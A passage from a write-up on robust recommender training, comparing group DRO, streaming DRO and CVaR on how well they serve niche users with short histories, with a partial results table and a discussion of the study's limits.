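| Group DRO, by popularity | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO, by length | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.347 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Streaming DRO, by length | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.202 | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
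| CVaR | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

Users with short histories had the worst recommendations, and CVaR improved these about 1.4 times as much as the better group DRO model did. CVaR also had the highest score in all but one of the other columns. For group DRO, grouping users by history length gave niche users better recommendations than grouping by popularity, even though popularity defines niche users. Results on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, were similar.

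CVaR may have succeeded partly because a "sample" here is a whole user. A user's loss is an average over many predictions in their history, so it is a better estimate of how well the model serves that person than the loss on a single image would be. In Williamson and Menon's terms, each user is already a small group. The data also have no misleading feature like the background in Waterbirds, and every form of DRO raised the overall score, so helping the worst-off users didn't require doing worse on the others.

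The researchers may have put group DRO at a disadvantage by choosing its step size by overall quality rather than by the worst group's score. The results for very small groups are also unreliable. In the most uneven split, only 20 users had long histories, and their score was 0.013 under ERM, 0 under group DRO and 0.083 under CVaR, with no statistically significant difference from ERM. Both groupings come from browsing behaviour, which affects how much the model can learn about a user. The study did not test groups defined by age or ethnicity, which shops often don't know.
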